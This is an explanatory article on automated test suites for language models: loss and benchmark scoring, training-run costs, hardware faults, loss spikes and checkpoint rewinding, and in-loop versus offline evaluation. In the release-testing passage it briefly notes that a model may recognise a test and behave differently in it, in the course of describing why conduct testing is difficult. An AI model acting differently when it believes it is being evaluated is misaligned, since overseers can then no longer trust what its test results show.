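# Automated test suites for AI models during training and before release

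## How a model is trained and what a test suite measures

An automated test suite for an AI model is a fixed set of tests that a program runs and scores with little or no human work. The companies and institutes that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, run these suites from early in training until release. Early scores help engineers judge whether training is going well, and later scores help the developer decide who, if anyone, may use the model.

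Automated test suites for AI models come partly from machine learning and partly from software engineering. People who train statistical models have long kept back some of their data as a validation set, which the model never learns from, and measured the model's errors on it during training. When those errors stop falling and begin to rise, the model has started to memorise its training data, and the engineer halts the run, a technique called early stopping. Programmers keep regression tests, which are small automatic checks that they rerun after every change to a program, in case the change broke something that used to work. Developers use a language model's test suite for both purposes, to see whether the model is still improving and whether it has lost a skill it had earlier.

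### The stages of training

A language model is a very large mathematical function with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, its weights. Given a stretch of text, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, a token being a word or a fragment of one. In pretraining, the first and longest stage, the training program feeds the model enormous amounts of text and compares its probabilities with the token that actually came next. The loss is the number that expresses how badly the model predicted. For a text of N tokens it is the average

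L = −(1/N) · Σ log p(token t | all tokens before t)

The loss on a token is 0.69 if the model gives the correct token a probability of one half, and 4.6 if the probability is one in a hundred. After each batch of text, the training program adjusts all the weights slightly to lower the loss.

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit research institute, publishes the whole training sequence for its models, which makes them a convenient example. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) report in *Olmo 3* that the larger model in that family, with 32 billion weights, was pretrained on 5.5 trillion tokens of web pages, academic papers and code. At about 8 million tokens a batch, this required well over 600,000 adjustments of the weights. Mid-training continued the same prediction task on 100 billion tokens of selected text rich in mathematics, code and worked questions. A further 100 billion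 tokens, many of them from long documents, taught the model to handle long inputs. The three stages took about 47 days.

The result is a base model, which continues text but does not yet behave like an assistant. Post-training turns it into one, and took about nine days for Olmo 3. Ettinger and colleagues first trained the model to imitate example replies, then on pairs of better and worse replies, and finally by reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and the training program adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. OpenAI uses this method to train its reasoning models to produce a long internal chain of thought before they respond.

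Throughout training, the program saves copies of the weights to disk. Each copy is called a checkpoint, or a "snapshot" in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its models Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Checkpoints are mainly there so that engineers can restart from the last copy, instead of from the beginning, when a machine fails. The 47 days for Olmo 3 include several kinds of such trouble. A checkpoint is also a complete, working model, so engineers can load it on other machines and test it while the run continues. They can return to it if later training damages the model, or continue training from it in several different ways. They can also merge it with another checkpoint, as Ettinger and colleagues did with the results of two parallel mid-training runs.

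### What a suite contains

The smallest unit of a suite is the test item, a single question or task. A benchmark is a set of items with a scoring rule, and a suite is a set of benchmarks that a developer runs together. In Ai2's *olmo-eval* (2026), a workbench for testing models under development, an engineer defines a benchmark by its data, how each item becomes a prompt, and how the program scores the answer. A separate component, the harness, controls how the model runs, for example on its own or with a search tool. The engineer can therefore test a model on the same questions with and without the tool and keep the scoring the same.

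Ai2's suite for base models has 43 benchmarks. Ettinger and colleagues average the scores within clusters such as mathematics, code and multiple-choice science, because changes to the training data are usually meant to improve a skill rather than one benchmark. They formed the clusters by collecting 23,000 scores from 70 existing models, grouping benchmarks that ranked the models similarly, and then moving a few by hand.

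A score from such a suite always depends on more than the model. Lambert gives an extreme example in *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation*, a lecture from a course on post-training. In one game-like environment, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without a harness and 97.1% with one that people had crafted for the task. The choice of test items also limits what developers can claim from a score. Open Evals, a team at the AI company Hugging Face, advises them to say only that a model is best on these samples of this task, which they hope represent the wider skill.

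### Scoring without a human

An evaluation is automated if no person judges whether each individual answer is correct. This definition comes from *Best Practice*, guidance by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union. Developers have four usual ways of judging answers automatically.

The cheapest is to look at probabilities and generate no text at all. Take this item:

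> The organ that pumps blood around the body is the …
> Options: heart, liver, brain

The program attaches each option to the sentence in turn, runs the model over the result, and adds up the log-probabilities of the option's tokens. It then divides the sum by the option's length, because short answers would otherwise have an advantage. The item counts as correct if "heart" scores highest. The method is fast and involves no random sampling, but Open Evals points out that it somewhat overstates the ability of weak models, because a model can prefer the right option among three and still write something else when it answers freely.

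Bits per byte is a finer measure computed from the same probabilities. It is the negative base-2 logarithm of the correct answer's probability, divided by the answer's length in bytes. Suppose the correct answer is "heart", which is five bytes long. An early checkpoint gives it a probability of 1/32 and a later one gives it 1/8, while "liver" stays at 1/4. Both checkpoints get the item wrong because "liver" is still more probable, but bits per byte falls from 1.0 to 0.6, an improvement that doesn't show up in the count of correct answers.

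For questions with a short definite answer, the program can let the model write and then match the final answer against a key:

> A baker makes 12 rolls an hour for 7 hours and burns 9 of them. How many are left to sell?
> Key: 75

The model may write a page of working, but the program extracts only the last number and compares it with 75. Most problems arise in the extraction. A crude program marks "seventy-five" wrong, or treats 1/3 and 0.333333 as different answers even when both should count. Lambert cites work in which a format mismatch alone lowered a model's score from 60% to nearly zero. A sudden drop in such a score can therefore come from a change in how the model writes its answers, even though its arithmetic is no worse.

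Code allows a stricter check, because the program can run it:

> Write a Python function that returns the second-largest distinct value in a list, or None if there is no such value.
> Unit tests: [4, 9, 9, 2] must give 4; [5, 5] must give None.

A unit test is a small check that a piece of code gives the required output for a given input. Here a solution that merely sorts the list and takes the second entry from the top returns 9 on the first list and fails. The model's code runs in a sandbox, a sealed-off environment where it can do no harm. Developers often report pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts solves the problem. They sample n attempts, count the c that pass, and compute

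pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the chance that k attempts drawn from the n are all failures. With ten attempts and three passes, pass@1 is 0.30 and pass@5 is about 0.92, so a score means little until one knows k.

The same principle also applies to tasks other than coding. IFEval, a benchmark for following instructions, consists of instructions that a program can verify, such as to write a given number of words or use a certain file format. TauBench, in which the model acts as an agent serving retail and airline customers, includes a check that the model's actions left the customer database in the correct state.

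Some answers have no key and no runnable check:

> A customer writes that her kettle arrived cracked and asks for her money back. The shop refunds damaged goods within 30 days. Write the shop's reply.
>
> Rubric: one point for acknowledging the damage, one for explaining how to get the refund, and one for promising nothing beyond the stated policy.

Some tests use a second language model to read the reply and award the points. Most questions about conduct, such as whether a reply is honest or gives in to pressure, need a model judge. These judges make errors, and the International Network tells evaluators to compare their scores with human scores on a representative sample. Some researchers prefer not to use them. *ArchSpace* (2026), a project that compares model architectures, excludes every task that needs a model judge from its score on HELMET, a benchmark of long inputs.

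### Why a half-trained model needs other tests

A developer cannot simply give every checkpoint the test meant for the finished model. The first reason is that a base model does not answer questions. Asked for the capital of France, it may well continue with more quiz questions, because lists of them are common in its training text. Evaluators get round this by putting solved examples into the prompt, so that the natural continuation is an answer in the same style. According to Lambert, they customarily use five examples for MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and eight for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

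Even with examples in the prompt, models early in training cannot handle questions with options labelled A to D, including when they know something about the subject. According to Open Evals, they learn this format only after extensive training. For small experiments, the team therefore recommends items like the heart and liver example above, where the model never sees the list of options. It recommends lettered questions only for the main run.

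A model may not yet have some of the skills being tested during pretraining. *How2Everything* (2026), which builds a benchmark from how-to procedures on the web, includes scores for checkpoints of an earlier Ai2 model with one billion weights. The model scored 0.06 at step 20,000, 0.96 at step 760,000 and 1.59 when pretraining ended at step 1.9 million. Mid-training then raised its score to 6.39. For comparison, the finished 32-billion-weight Olmo 3 scored 43.16. An engineer who relied on this benchmark would have seen almost no progress throughout pretraining. *ArchSpace* also found a large jump at mid-training on Ai2's main suite for base models, from 27.9 to 46.3 for one design and from 26.2 to 40.5 for another. The project raised the limit on input length between the two measurements, however, so part of the gain may come from that change.

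Ettinger and colleagues responded by splitting their suite into three. The "easy" version measures bits per byte on the correct answers and gives a usable signal for models with fewer than a billion weights. The main version uses ordinary scores and is meant for the full-size run and mid-training. The third tests the finished chat models. Developers mostly have to wait until post-training to test an assistant's conduct, because a base model has not yet learned to refuse anything or to follow a developer's rules.

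### Choosing a design, watching a run, approving a release

Developers use test scores for three decisions, and a benchmark that suits one may be of little use for another.

Developers first decide how to build the model. A full-size run costs too much to repeat, so they compare designs on small models. To choose the proportions of their training data, Ettinger and colleagues trained many models of only 30 million weights, each on a different mixture, and scored them all on the easy suite. Their rule of thumb is five models for every source of data, so 24 topics call for about 120 models. They then fitted a formula for each benchmark that predicts the score of any mixture, and used the formulas to search for the best mixture. The small models are all useless as assistants, but the benchmarks only have to rank them in the right order.

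Once the real training run is under way, engineers test successive checkpoints to confirm that the model is learning and that no fault has set it back. They keep the tests and settings the same so that they can measure the change from one checkpoint to the next. Ai2's workbench compares the answers of two checkpoints question by question, which can reveal a decline that the average score hides. Engineers also use the scores to choose which checkpoint to take forward. In the first step of post-training, Ettinger and colleagues ran four versions in parallel for 36 hours, then spent about 12 more hours testing, merging and confirming the choice.

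For a finished model, the absolute level of ability matters. A developer that has decided a certain ability to help with weapons or cyberattacks calls for extra protection needs to know whether the model has it. An ordinary assistant may refuse the test questions, and a refusal doesn't show whether it has the ability. Developers therefore also test a "helpful-only" version, trained without safeguards. Anthropic ran the helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 through a simulated influence campaign, and the score fell within the range that the company associates with one of its risk thresholds. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test appeared to have hit its ceiling and the campaign's targets were simulated people. Tests of conduct, by contrast, need the version that users will get, and they are harder to run well because a model may recognise a test and behave differently in it.

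Anthropic runs most of these tests itself. Outside evaluators also test versions of a model with and without training to avoid harmful behaviour, and Anthropic considers their findings when deciding whether to release the model. In April 2026 Anthropic chose not to make Claude Mythos Preview generally available, citing the large increase in its capabilities, and instead gave it to a limited set of partners for defensive cybersecurity work.

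## Why developers watch expensive training runs closely

Pretraining ties up thousands of chips for weeks or months, and a fault can spoil the model without stopping the run. Until somebody notices, the developer pays for computing it will have to throw away.

### What a run costs

If a developer trained a large model on 16,000 chips for 90 days at 2 dollars per chip-hour, each day would cost 16,000 × 24 × 2 = 768,000 dollars, and the whole run would cost about 69 million. If each step, meaning one adjustment of the weights, took 20 seconds, the run would have roughly 389,000 steps, at about 178 dollars each. Twenty seconds is about the average for normal steps on Meta's very large clusters, according to *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026).

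If a programming error damages the model from the first step, the developer has to start again once engineers find it. The developer loses 7.7 million dollars if they find the error on day 10 and 46 million if they find it on day 60. The later discovery wastes about 38 million dollars more and delays the finished model by another 50 days. Halting the run for a day to investigate a suspicious sign costs a fiftieth of that 38 million, so it saves money on average if more than one in 50 such signs points to a fault of this kind. Most faults do less damage, but engineers can often investigate on other machines without halting the run.

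The largest real runs cost several times as much as the invented one. Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps a database of AI models, estimates the price of a run by dividing the number of arithmetic operations in it by the number that one chip performs per hour in practice, then multiplying the resulting chip-hours by a price per hour. *Grok 4 was one of the most expensive AI models to train*, a news item, reports the institute's estimate that xAI spent around 490 million dollars on training Grok 4. That is more than nine times the estimate for Meta's Llama 3, which implies roughly 50 million dollars for the latter. The invented run is therefore close to Llama 3 in price and costs about a seventh as much as Grok 4.

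Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts Epoch AI's figures up to July 2026. The price of the most expensive training run has risen about tenfold since GPT-4 in 2023, to hundreds of millions of dollars. An older Epoch AI study of 45 leading models found that costs grew 2.4 times a year, which would have meant an eighteenfold rise over the same period. The slowdown may not be real, because the estimates have substantial uncertainty and cover only some models. Developers also spend far more on computing than their final training runs cost. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure for all purposes in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*.

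### Chips that fail

In most large training runs, each chip processes a share of the batch, and none can start the next step until they have all exchanged results. One broken chip can therefore stop a run that uses 16,000 of them.

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives detailed figures for a training run about as large as the invented one. Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on about 16,000 GPUs, the chips most commonly used for AI, and counted 466 interruptions over 54 days. It had planned 47 of them, for maintenance or changes to the run. The other 419 were unexpected, about one every three hours, and Meta attributed some 78% of these to confirmed or suspected hardware trouble. Software handled nearly all the interruptions, and engineers had to do significant work by hand only three times. The chips spent more than 90% of the time on useful training. Losing a tenth of the invented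 run would cost 6.9 million dollars.

Meta has since reduced these losses. Salpekar and colleagues report that a job on about 32,000 GPUs spent 95% to 97% of its time on training, with 2.3 interruptions a day for every 1,000 servers. With eight chips per server, the invented run would have four or five interruptions a day and lose 2 to 3.5 million dollars. With 100,000 GPUs, however, the same engineers expect a failure every 18 minutes and need up to 10 minutes to restart, so only 44% of the time would go into training. They raised this to 80% by dividing the chips into groups that each hold a full copy of the model, so only the group with the broken chip has to restart.

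Some faulty chips keep running but return wrong numbers, a problem engineers call silent data corruption. Unlike a crash, it can go unnoticed. *LLM-PRISM* (2026), a study of such faults, reports that Google estimated this happened every week or two while it trained its Gemini models, and that Meta blamed it for six of the Llama 3 interruptions. In Meta's later job on 32,000 GPUs, engineers traced 37 interruptions from numerical errors to seven servers, after investigations that took between several hours and several days. They found some of the silent corruption only when they tested the model. In one case, 32 neighbouring weights out of 2 trillion had jumped by more than ten million, and engineers used the position of those weights to identify the server that held them.

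ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, looks for hidden faults by watching for fivefold jumps in the loss or in the gradient norm, a measure of how strongly a batch pushes the weights to change. Over three months on 9,600 GPUs, its system found 5,948 faults that had produced no error message and 38,236 that had. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026), which cites these figures, points out that by the time the loss jumps, the fault has already affected the training.

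### Loss spikes and rewinding

After a loss spike, the loss often returns to its earlier trend within a few steps, but sometimes it stays high or keeps climbing, which engineers call divergence. They usually respond by restarting training from a checkpoint saved before the spike.

Google's PaLM, a model with 540 billion weights, was one of two models from 2022 that made close monitoring of training runs well known. *COPUS* (2026), a paper on batch sizes, reports roughly 20 loss spikes during PaLM's training. *A Theory on Adam Instability in Large-Scale Machine Learning* (2023) recounts that Google's engineers restarted from a checkpoint about 100 steps before each spike and skipped 200 to 500 batches so that the model would not train on the same data again.

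Meta published its engineers' logbook from training OPT-175B. *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) describes two months on 992 GPUs, during which hardware failures forced engineers to restart the run by hand at least 35 times and replace over 100 machines. The loss also diverged repeatedly. Each time, the engineers went back to an earlier checkpoint and lowered the learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the weights. They chose a checkpoint after which the numbers in the model's last layer shrank instead of growing without limit. They also tried a simpler method of updating the weights, but progress soon stalled and they switched back.

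Skipping data makes sense when bad data causes the spikes, as it sometimes does. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) traces two spikes at the very start of a run to text with almost no variety, such as a single token repeated over the whole input. In other cases, the model itself is unstable. *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (2026) describes a small, spike-prone model whose spikes returned later even though researchers had skipped every batch with an abnormally high loss and gone back to an earlier state. Chance also matters. In *An Empirical Study on Noisy Data and LLM Pretraining Loss Divergence* (2026), two of four runs that differed only in their random starting numbers diverged. However, none of the 20 runs on clean text at any model size in that study diverged, so better data does make divergence less likely.

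Developers of recent models report very different degrees of training stability. Meta saw few spikes in Llama 3 and never had to correct a divergence. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) reports a single spike in a whole run. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the Chinese developer DeepSeek had notable trouble with its newest large models and found that rewinding alone did not keep the spikes from coming back.

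The most detailed recent account is *K2-Horizon* (2026), by the K2 Team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence. Four of the team's six models trained stably. During the 450,000 steps of pretraining for the largest, which has 375 billion weights, the team had to rewind 40 times by more than 250 steps. It counted 376 spikes in that run, 222 of them in stretches of training that it later discarded. Spikes continued late into training, whereas in the team's previous model, described in *K2-V2* (2025), the vast majority came in the first 40% of the run. The team suspects the learning rate is responsible, because it lowered the rate gradually for the earlier model and kept it at its peak for the new one.

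Every 30 minutes, a program monitoring the K2 runs checks the last 35 minutes of loss values, which were normally around 0.9 for the largest model. If ten steps in a row exceed 0.97 and at least one of them exceeds 1.2, the program restarts the run from the last checkpoint before the trouble. The team saves a checkpoint about every 250 steps, so a restart usually loses little progress. A looser test only sends the engineers a message. The gradient norm would be of little use as an earlier alarm because it rose measurably only in the last ten steps before a spike.

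Automatic restarts can also get stuck. Near step 199,555 the loss jumped from 0.9 to about 18. The run resumed from step 199,500, and five of the six attempts that reached step 199,538 spiked again within a few steps. Going back to step 196,000 got the run past that point, but new spikes appeared near step 200,520. The run then resumed from step 200,500 more than forty times before it went back to step 200,000. The team sets no limit on such repeats because it treats them as a sign that an engineer should choose an earlier checkpoint. If each attempt took half an hour, forty would cost $640,000 on the invented run.

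### What the loss curve misses

A loss curve takes little extra computation, because the training program already calculates the loss at every step. Developers can use it to spot a sudden breakdown within minutes, but it is much less useful for finding a fault that makes the model learn slightly worse throughout the run.

Hugging Face had such a fault in 2025 while training SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion weights, on 384 GPUs. For the first two days, the loss fell and the benchmark scores rose, according to Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025). But the engineers had kept checkpoints of SmolLM2, an older model with 1.7 billion weights, and compared the two models at the same points in training. After about 1 trillion of the planned 11 trillion tokens, the new model was scoring lower than the old one, despite its greater size and better data.

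Hugging Face's engineers had already tested nearly everything else that was new, so they suspected the way the program split the model. SmolLM3 did not fit in one chip's memory, so the program divided its weights between two. Each chip filled its part with random starting values, but both used the same seed, the number that starts a random number generator, so the two parts began with related values when they should have been independent. To check, the engineers trained a 1.7-billion-weight model with and without the split, and the split version had a consistently higher loss and lower benchmark scores. They fixed the bug within a day of noticing the problem and restarted training from the beginning. Hugging Face estimated that the original run would have produced a model about as good as SmolLM2 for almost twice the cost.

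The bug raised the loss, but nobody could see this from one smooth curve. The engineers needed something to compare the curve with, such as an older model's checkpoints or a forecast made before the run. Benchmark scores were easier to compare because both models had answered the same questions. In the hypothetical run, a restart at the same stage would come on day 8 and waste $6.3 million.

While OpenAI was training GPT-4.5, which it released in early 2025, the run crashed perhaps once in a hundred or a thousand steps. An OpenAI engineer called that rate "very easy to dismiss" in remarks transcribed in *GPT 4.5*. The team kept looking for the cause and found a bug in the function that adds up numbers in PyTorch, the software library that most developers use for training. ZenML, a maker of machine-learning tools, writes that the bug appeared rarely but consistently across the run. According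 to Weights & Biases, whose software records training runs, it led to wrong results without any error message, and OpenAI's engineers needed extensive debugging to isolate it. A fault like this is hard to tell from the ordinary hardware failures of a large cluster, and an engineer who simply restarts after each crash may never find it.

The loss can also change because of the training data alone. When the K2 Team changed the mixture of training text halfway through, the average loss rose from 0.88 to 1.10 because the new text was harder to predict. An alarm with fixed limits has to be reset after such a change. The Mellum2 team saw 16 regular dips in the loss in each phase of training, caused by duplicate documents at the same place in every portion of the data. They found no effect on the training.

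A model can also get worse at one skill while its overall loss barely changes, because the loss is an average over all the text. Suppose that 2% of the tokens are mathematics and the model's loss on them rises by 0.2. The overall loss rises by only 0.004, too little to notice among the ordinary fluctuations, while a mathematics benchmark might show a clear decline. The choice of validation text also matters. OpenAI's staff measure the loss on the company's own internal code, which they know the model has never seen.

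Engineers also watch measurements from inside the model, because the loss and test scores can show that something is wrong without showing what it is. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes an example from Arcee, an American developer. Its model Trinity Large sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks, called experts. In the first runs, the loss initially fell as expected. Then the work became increasingly uneven across the experts, some of them collapsed, and both the loss and the test scores stopped improving. The engineers needed the measure of uneven work to identify the problem. One of the safeguards they added had no effect because a bug in the code had set its strength to zero.

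### Responding to a warning

If a warning comes on day 30 of the hypothetical run, the developer has already spent $23 million. It can continue, return to an earlier checkpoint, change a setting, start again or abandon the run.

| Response on day 30 | Cost on the invented run, in dollars |
|---|---|
| Continue | Nothing if the model recovers; 768,000 for every further day of training that the developer later has to discard |
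| Rewind 100 steps and skip 500 batches | 18,000, and about 0.1% of the training data |
| Rewind 4,217 steps, the most that K2's largest model needed | 750,000 |
| Change a setting, if the remaining 60 days then take 5% longer | 2.3 million |
| Restart from the beginning | 23 million and 30 days |
| Stop for good | 23 million, with no finished model; the developer keeps the other 46 million |

Continuing a run after something looks wrong is often the right choice. A member of the GPT-4.5 team, asked how often something looked really bad and then turned out to be fine, answered "probably about half the time". The length of a spike helps engineers judge how serious it is. *Every FLOP Counts* (2025), on a Chinese model with 300 billion weights, separates narrow spikes, which last a few steps and do little harm, from wide ones, which can push benchmark scores close to random guessing. Engineers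 can also check for damage directly by testing the checkpoints on either side of a spike, and Open Evals gives this as one reason for testing a model during training. For *BioMatrix* (2026), a model of biological data, researchers left every spike alone, compared such pairs of checkpoints on text kept out of training, and found no meaningful difference. This is reassuring about brief spikes when developers extend an existing model, as the researchers did at two sizes, but it is little evidence about wide ones.

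Rewinding takes so few resources that developers can automate it, as the K2 Team does, but the problem can return, as it did for DeepSeek. *Model Merging in Pre-training of Large Language Models* (2025) describes a variation in which developers average the weights of several checkpoints from before the spike and continue training from the average. Averaging three checkpoints returned a small model to its original course after a collapse. The researchers caused that collapse deliberately, since doing the same to a large model would have cost too much, so the method's value in a full-size run is less certain. *Every FLOP Counts* describes a method that avoids rewinding. When the engineers detect a spike, they discard that weight update and mix the data back in later so that the model can still learn from it.

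When spikes keep returning, the natural next step is to change a setting. The OPT engineers lowered the learning rate, which helped, but a lower rate can also slow learning, and the 5% in the table is only a guess at the size of this effect. DeepSeek used a temporary change. Its models divide the work among experts, and a component called the router chooses which experts handle each token. After a spike, a program rewinds training a short way and updates the router out of step with the rest of the model for a while before returning to normal training. DeepSeek reports almost no overhead and no loss of quality. If scores improve after a change made mid-run, however, engineers cannot easily tell whether the change was the reason.

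A restart makes sense when the fault affects everything the model has learned, as the wrong starting values did in SmolLM3. Restarting costs more each day the run continues. On day 8 of the invented run, the decision is fairly easy. By day 60, a restart means discarding $46 million of work, and many developers would probably rather finish a somewhat weaker model.

There is little public evidence about runs that developers abandoned for good. Hugging Face remarks that published reports describe what worked, and a company that gives up on a model has little reason to write about it. The published rates of trouble therefore come mostly from runs that ended well, and are probably lower than the rates for all large runs. In the invented run, stopping on day 30 is the better choice if the developer expects the finished model to be worth less than the $46 million still to be spent. The $23 million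 already spent should not affect that decision.

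## How a test suite runs inside a training run

Developers test a model during training in two ways. With in-loop evaluation, the training program pauses at set intervals to run the tests itself. With offline evaluation, other machines load a saved checkpoint and test it while training continues. The choice limits which tests are practical and, on a large cluster, greatly affects their cost.

### One test cycle

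Ai2 trains its Olmo models with an open-source program called OLMo-core. Engineers can attach callbacks to it, which are small pieces of code that run at certain moments, such as the end of each training step. The callback for testing is in OLMo-core's *Source code for olmo_core.train.callbacks.evaluator_callback*. In outline, it works like this:

```
after each training step:
    if step > 1 and (step is a multiple of 1000
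                     or step is in fixed_steps):
        for each benchmark in the suite:
            clear the old totals
            for each batch of questions:
                run the model without changing its weights
                add the results to the totals
            compute the score and record it
        record how long the tests took
    continue training
```

A test cycle starts when training reaches a set step count, by default every 1,000 steps. Engineers can add a list of fixed steps, for instance to test more often early on, when the model changes fastest. They can also switch on a test at start-up, before any training. In a new run, this exposes a broken benchmark before it can interrupt training. After a restart, it gives them a score to compare with the one from before the crash. If they also set the program to quit after its first test, they can test an old checkpoint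 without training it further.

The weights are already in the chips' memory, so the program doesn't have to save or copy anything before a test. OLMo-core saves checkpoints on a separate schedule, by default every 250 steps. With the default test and checkpoint intervals, every test falls on a step with a saved checkpoint that engineers can later return to.

Next, the program turns each question into text for the model. The earlier question about the organ that pumps blood becomes three texts, one for each option, usually with a few solved examples in front. Small formatting choices can change the score. *OLMES* (2024), Ai2's standard for running benchmarks, points out that researchers who used different setups reached different results and conclusions. Engineers therefore keep the format fixed throughout a run so they don't mistake the effect of new wording for a change in the model.

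The program divides the texts among the chips, and the model assigns a probability to every token. The program can compute several scores at once from these probabilities, including the share of correct answers, that share corrected for answer length, and bits per byte. A separate evaluator measures the loss on validation text. At the end of each benchmark, the program combines the results from all the chips into one score. It also lists the benchmarks from fastest to slowest, so engineers can see which ones delay the run.

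The scores then go to a chart, where engineers compare them with earlier scores. Automatic alerts are more common for crashes than for bad scores. OLMo-core's *Source code for olmo_core.train.callbacks.slack_notifier* can send engineers a Slack message when a run ends, or only when it fails. Falling benchmark scores don't count as a failure, so somebody has to look at the chart or write a rule to catch them. Hugging Face's *Callbacks*, a guide to its training library, includes a rule that ends training after three tests in a row without an improvement of at least 0.001. That may suit a short run on a small model. On a run that costs $768,000 a day, three flat scores are hardly a reason to stop, though they are a reason to test the checkpoint more thoroughly.

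### Testing a saved checkpoint instead

OLMo-core cannot run its in-loop benchmarks when engineers split individual layers, or single long inputs, across several chips. Scoring an answer requires the model's full list of probabilities for the next token, which is not available under either kind of split. The benchmarks then stop and show an error message with instructions to switch them off. Ettinger and colleagues split inputs in this way when they trained Olmo 3 to handle long documents, so this code could not run its benchmarks during that stage.

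Offline evaluation avoids the problem because the test machines don't have to split the model the way the training cluster does. The training program saves a checkpoint, another program converts it to a common format, and a separate server loads it and runs the suite. In pretrain-experiments, a tool that alternates stretches of training with tests, each test is a script that receives the checkpoint's location and writes its results to a file. The tool's documentation recommends installing the benchmark software separately because it can conflict with the training software.

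When two sets of software run a model, engineers have to make sure that both run it the same way. Ettinger and colleagues ran their suite in vLLM, a program for running language models quickly, and used a single version throughout development because scores can differ between versions. They used a newer version for all the scores in their final report.

Engineers can also prepare a checkpoint before they test it. Mid-run, the learning rate is still high, and the model usually scores lower than it would if they finished training from that point by gradually lowering the rate. For the 7-billion-weight Olmo 3 model, Ettinger and colleagues could lower the learning rate to zero at regular intervals and test the result. This took too much compute for the 32-billion-weight model, so they averaged the weights of four checkpoints saved 1,000 steps apart and tested the average. OLMo-core can record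 the scores of such merged models under a separate label, so that engineers don't confuse them with those of the raw checkpoints.

### What the tests cost

Suppose that the invented run trains a model with 200 billion weights on 40 trillion tokens. Running a model on text takes about two arithmetic operations per weight for each token, an approximation that *Training LLMs over Neurally Compressed Text* (2024) also uses. Training takes about six, because the program must also work out how to change every weight. The whole run therefore needs

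6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (4 × 10¹³) = 4.8 × 10²⁵ operations.

A suite of 10,000 questions with four options each contains 40,000 texts. At 500 tokens per text, including the solved examples, that makes 20 million tokens, and one test needs

2 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (2 × 10⁷) = 8 × 10¹⁸ operations.

If the developer runs the suite 300 times, about once every 1,300 steps, the tests use 0.005% of the training compute, which costs about $3,500.

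The waiting costs far more. If all 16,000 chips are idle or nearly idle for five minutes during each test, the 300 pauses add up to 25 hours and cost $800,000. At its normal training speed, the cluster could do the calculations for one test in 1.3 seconds. The test takes longer because 40,000 texts amount to only two or three per chip, too few to keep the chips busy, and every chip has to wait for the slowest one.

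Running the same suite offline would need only one server. The weights take up 400 gigabytes at two bytes each, so they fit on eight chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. If these chips work as efficiently as they do in training, each test would take 43 minutes. The developer can reserve the server for all 90 days for about $35,000. In-loop evaluation would be cheaper only if each pause lasted less than 13 seconds.

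The delay in getting an offline result matters less than the gap between tests. During the 43-minute delay, the developer spends $23,000 on training that it may have to throw away, compared with $230,000 during the 7.2 hours between tests. Testing twice as often would do more to catch a fault early than getting each result immediately.

In-loop evaluation is often the sensible choice for small experiments. A five-minute pause on 64 chips costs about $11, less than the engineer's time needed to set up a second system would cost.

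### Long answers and agent tasks

The calculations above assume that the model only processes text it is given. It can process all the tokens of that text at once, but it has to generate an answer one token at a time because each token depends on those before it. For every new token, the chips must read the weights from memory again. They spend much of their time moving data, and adding chips does little to speed up a single answer.

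Suppose the suite instead requires 40,000 reasoned answers averaging 10,000 tokens each. The calculations for 300 tests still use only 0.1% of the training compute. But if the longest answer has 40,000 tokens and the model writes 40 tokens a second, the whole cluster waits 17 minutes for that one answer, and 300 such waits cost $2.7 million. A separate eight-chip server that works on many answers at once might write 4,000 tokens a second in total and finish one test in 28 hours. Four such servers could keep up with the run for about $140,000.

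*Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* (Liu, Lun and colleagues, 2026) reports timings for Olmo 3 models with 7 billion weights. The base model took 5.9 hours to write about 236,000 answers. The version trained to reason at length took 112 hours to write about 136,000, or roughly 33 times as long per answer, although its questions included two especially hard exams. Ettinger and colleagues likewise found that tests used a larger share of their computing in post-training, partly because of long answers.

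In agent tasks, the model also has to wait for its tools. If it runs a program 50 times and each run takes 30 seconds, the task includes 25 minutes of waiting, however fast the model writes. Leaving the invented cluster idle for that long would cost $13,000 for a single test. A separate server can work on other tasks while it waits. Agent tasks also need a sandbox for each attempt. Automated behavioural audits, in which one model plays out scenarios with another, need chips for the other models as well.

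Developers can still include tests that require written answers in an in-loop suite. *Pretraining with downstream validation*, documentation from the AI chip maker Cerebras, explains how to add benchmarks that require written answers or code to the settings of a pretraining run. Including such tests is reasonable when the answers are short or the cluster is small.

### Building a suite for each stage

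Ettinger and colleagues split the Olmo 3 suite into an easy and a main version because the main version was too difficult to show any improvement in small models. The largest models they trained from scratch to compare data had one billion weights and were trained on 100 billion tokens. They tested 25 small models and 70 larger ones to find out at what scale each benchmark begins to give useful results.

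The easy suite measures bits per byte, so every task needs a known correct answer. For mathematics problems this is a human-written solution, and for programming tasks it is the reference program. Some tasks in other programming languages had no published solutions, so the team had OpenAI's o4-mini write them in 16 languages. The easy suite showed progress even in models with 190 million weights. The team also checked that it ranked models in much the same order as the main suite. Without this check, a developer could choose training data that makes correct solutions more probable without helping the model produce them.

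When a model writes a short answer to a factual question, the program compares it with a list of accepted answers. The list is often incomplete, so the model loses points for correct answers that aren't on it. Ettinger and colleagues therefore converted five such benchmarks to multiple choice, using a stronger model to write plausible wrong answers. They also wrote BasicSkills, a set of simple tasks covering arithmetic, text manipulation and other abilities that require no outside knowledge.

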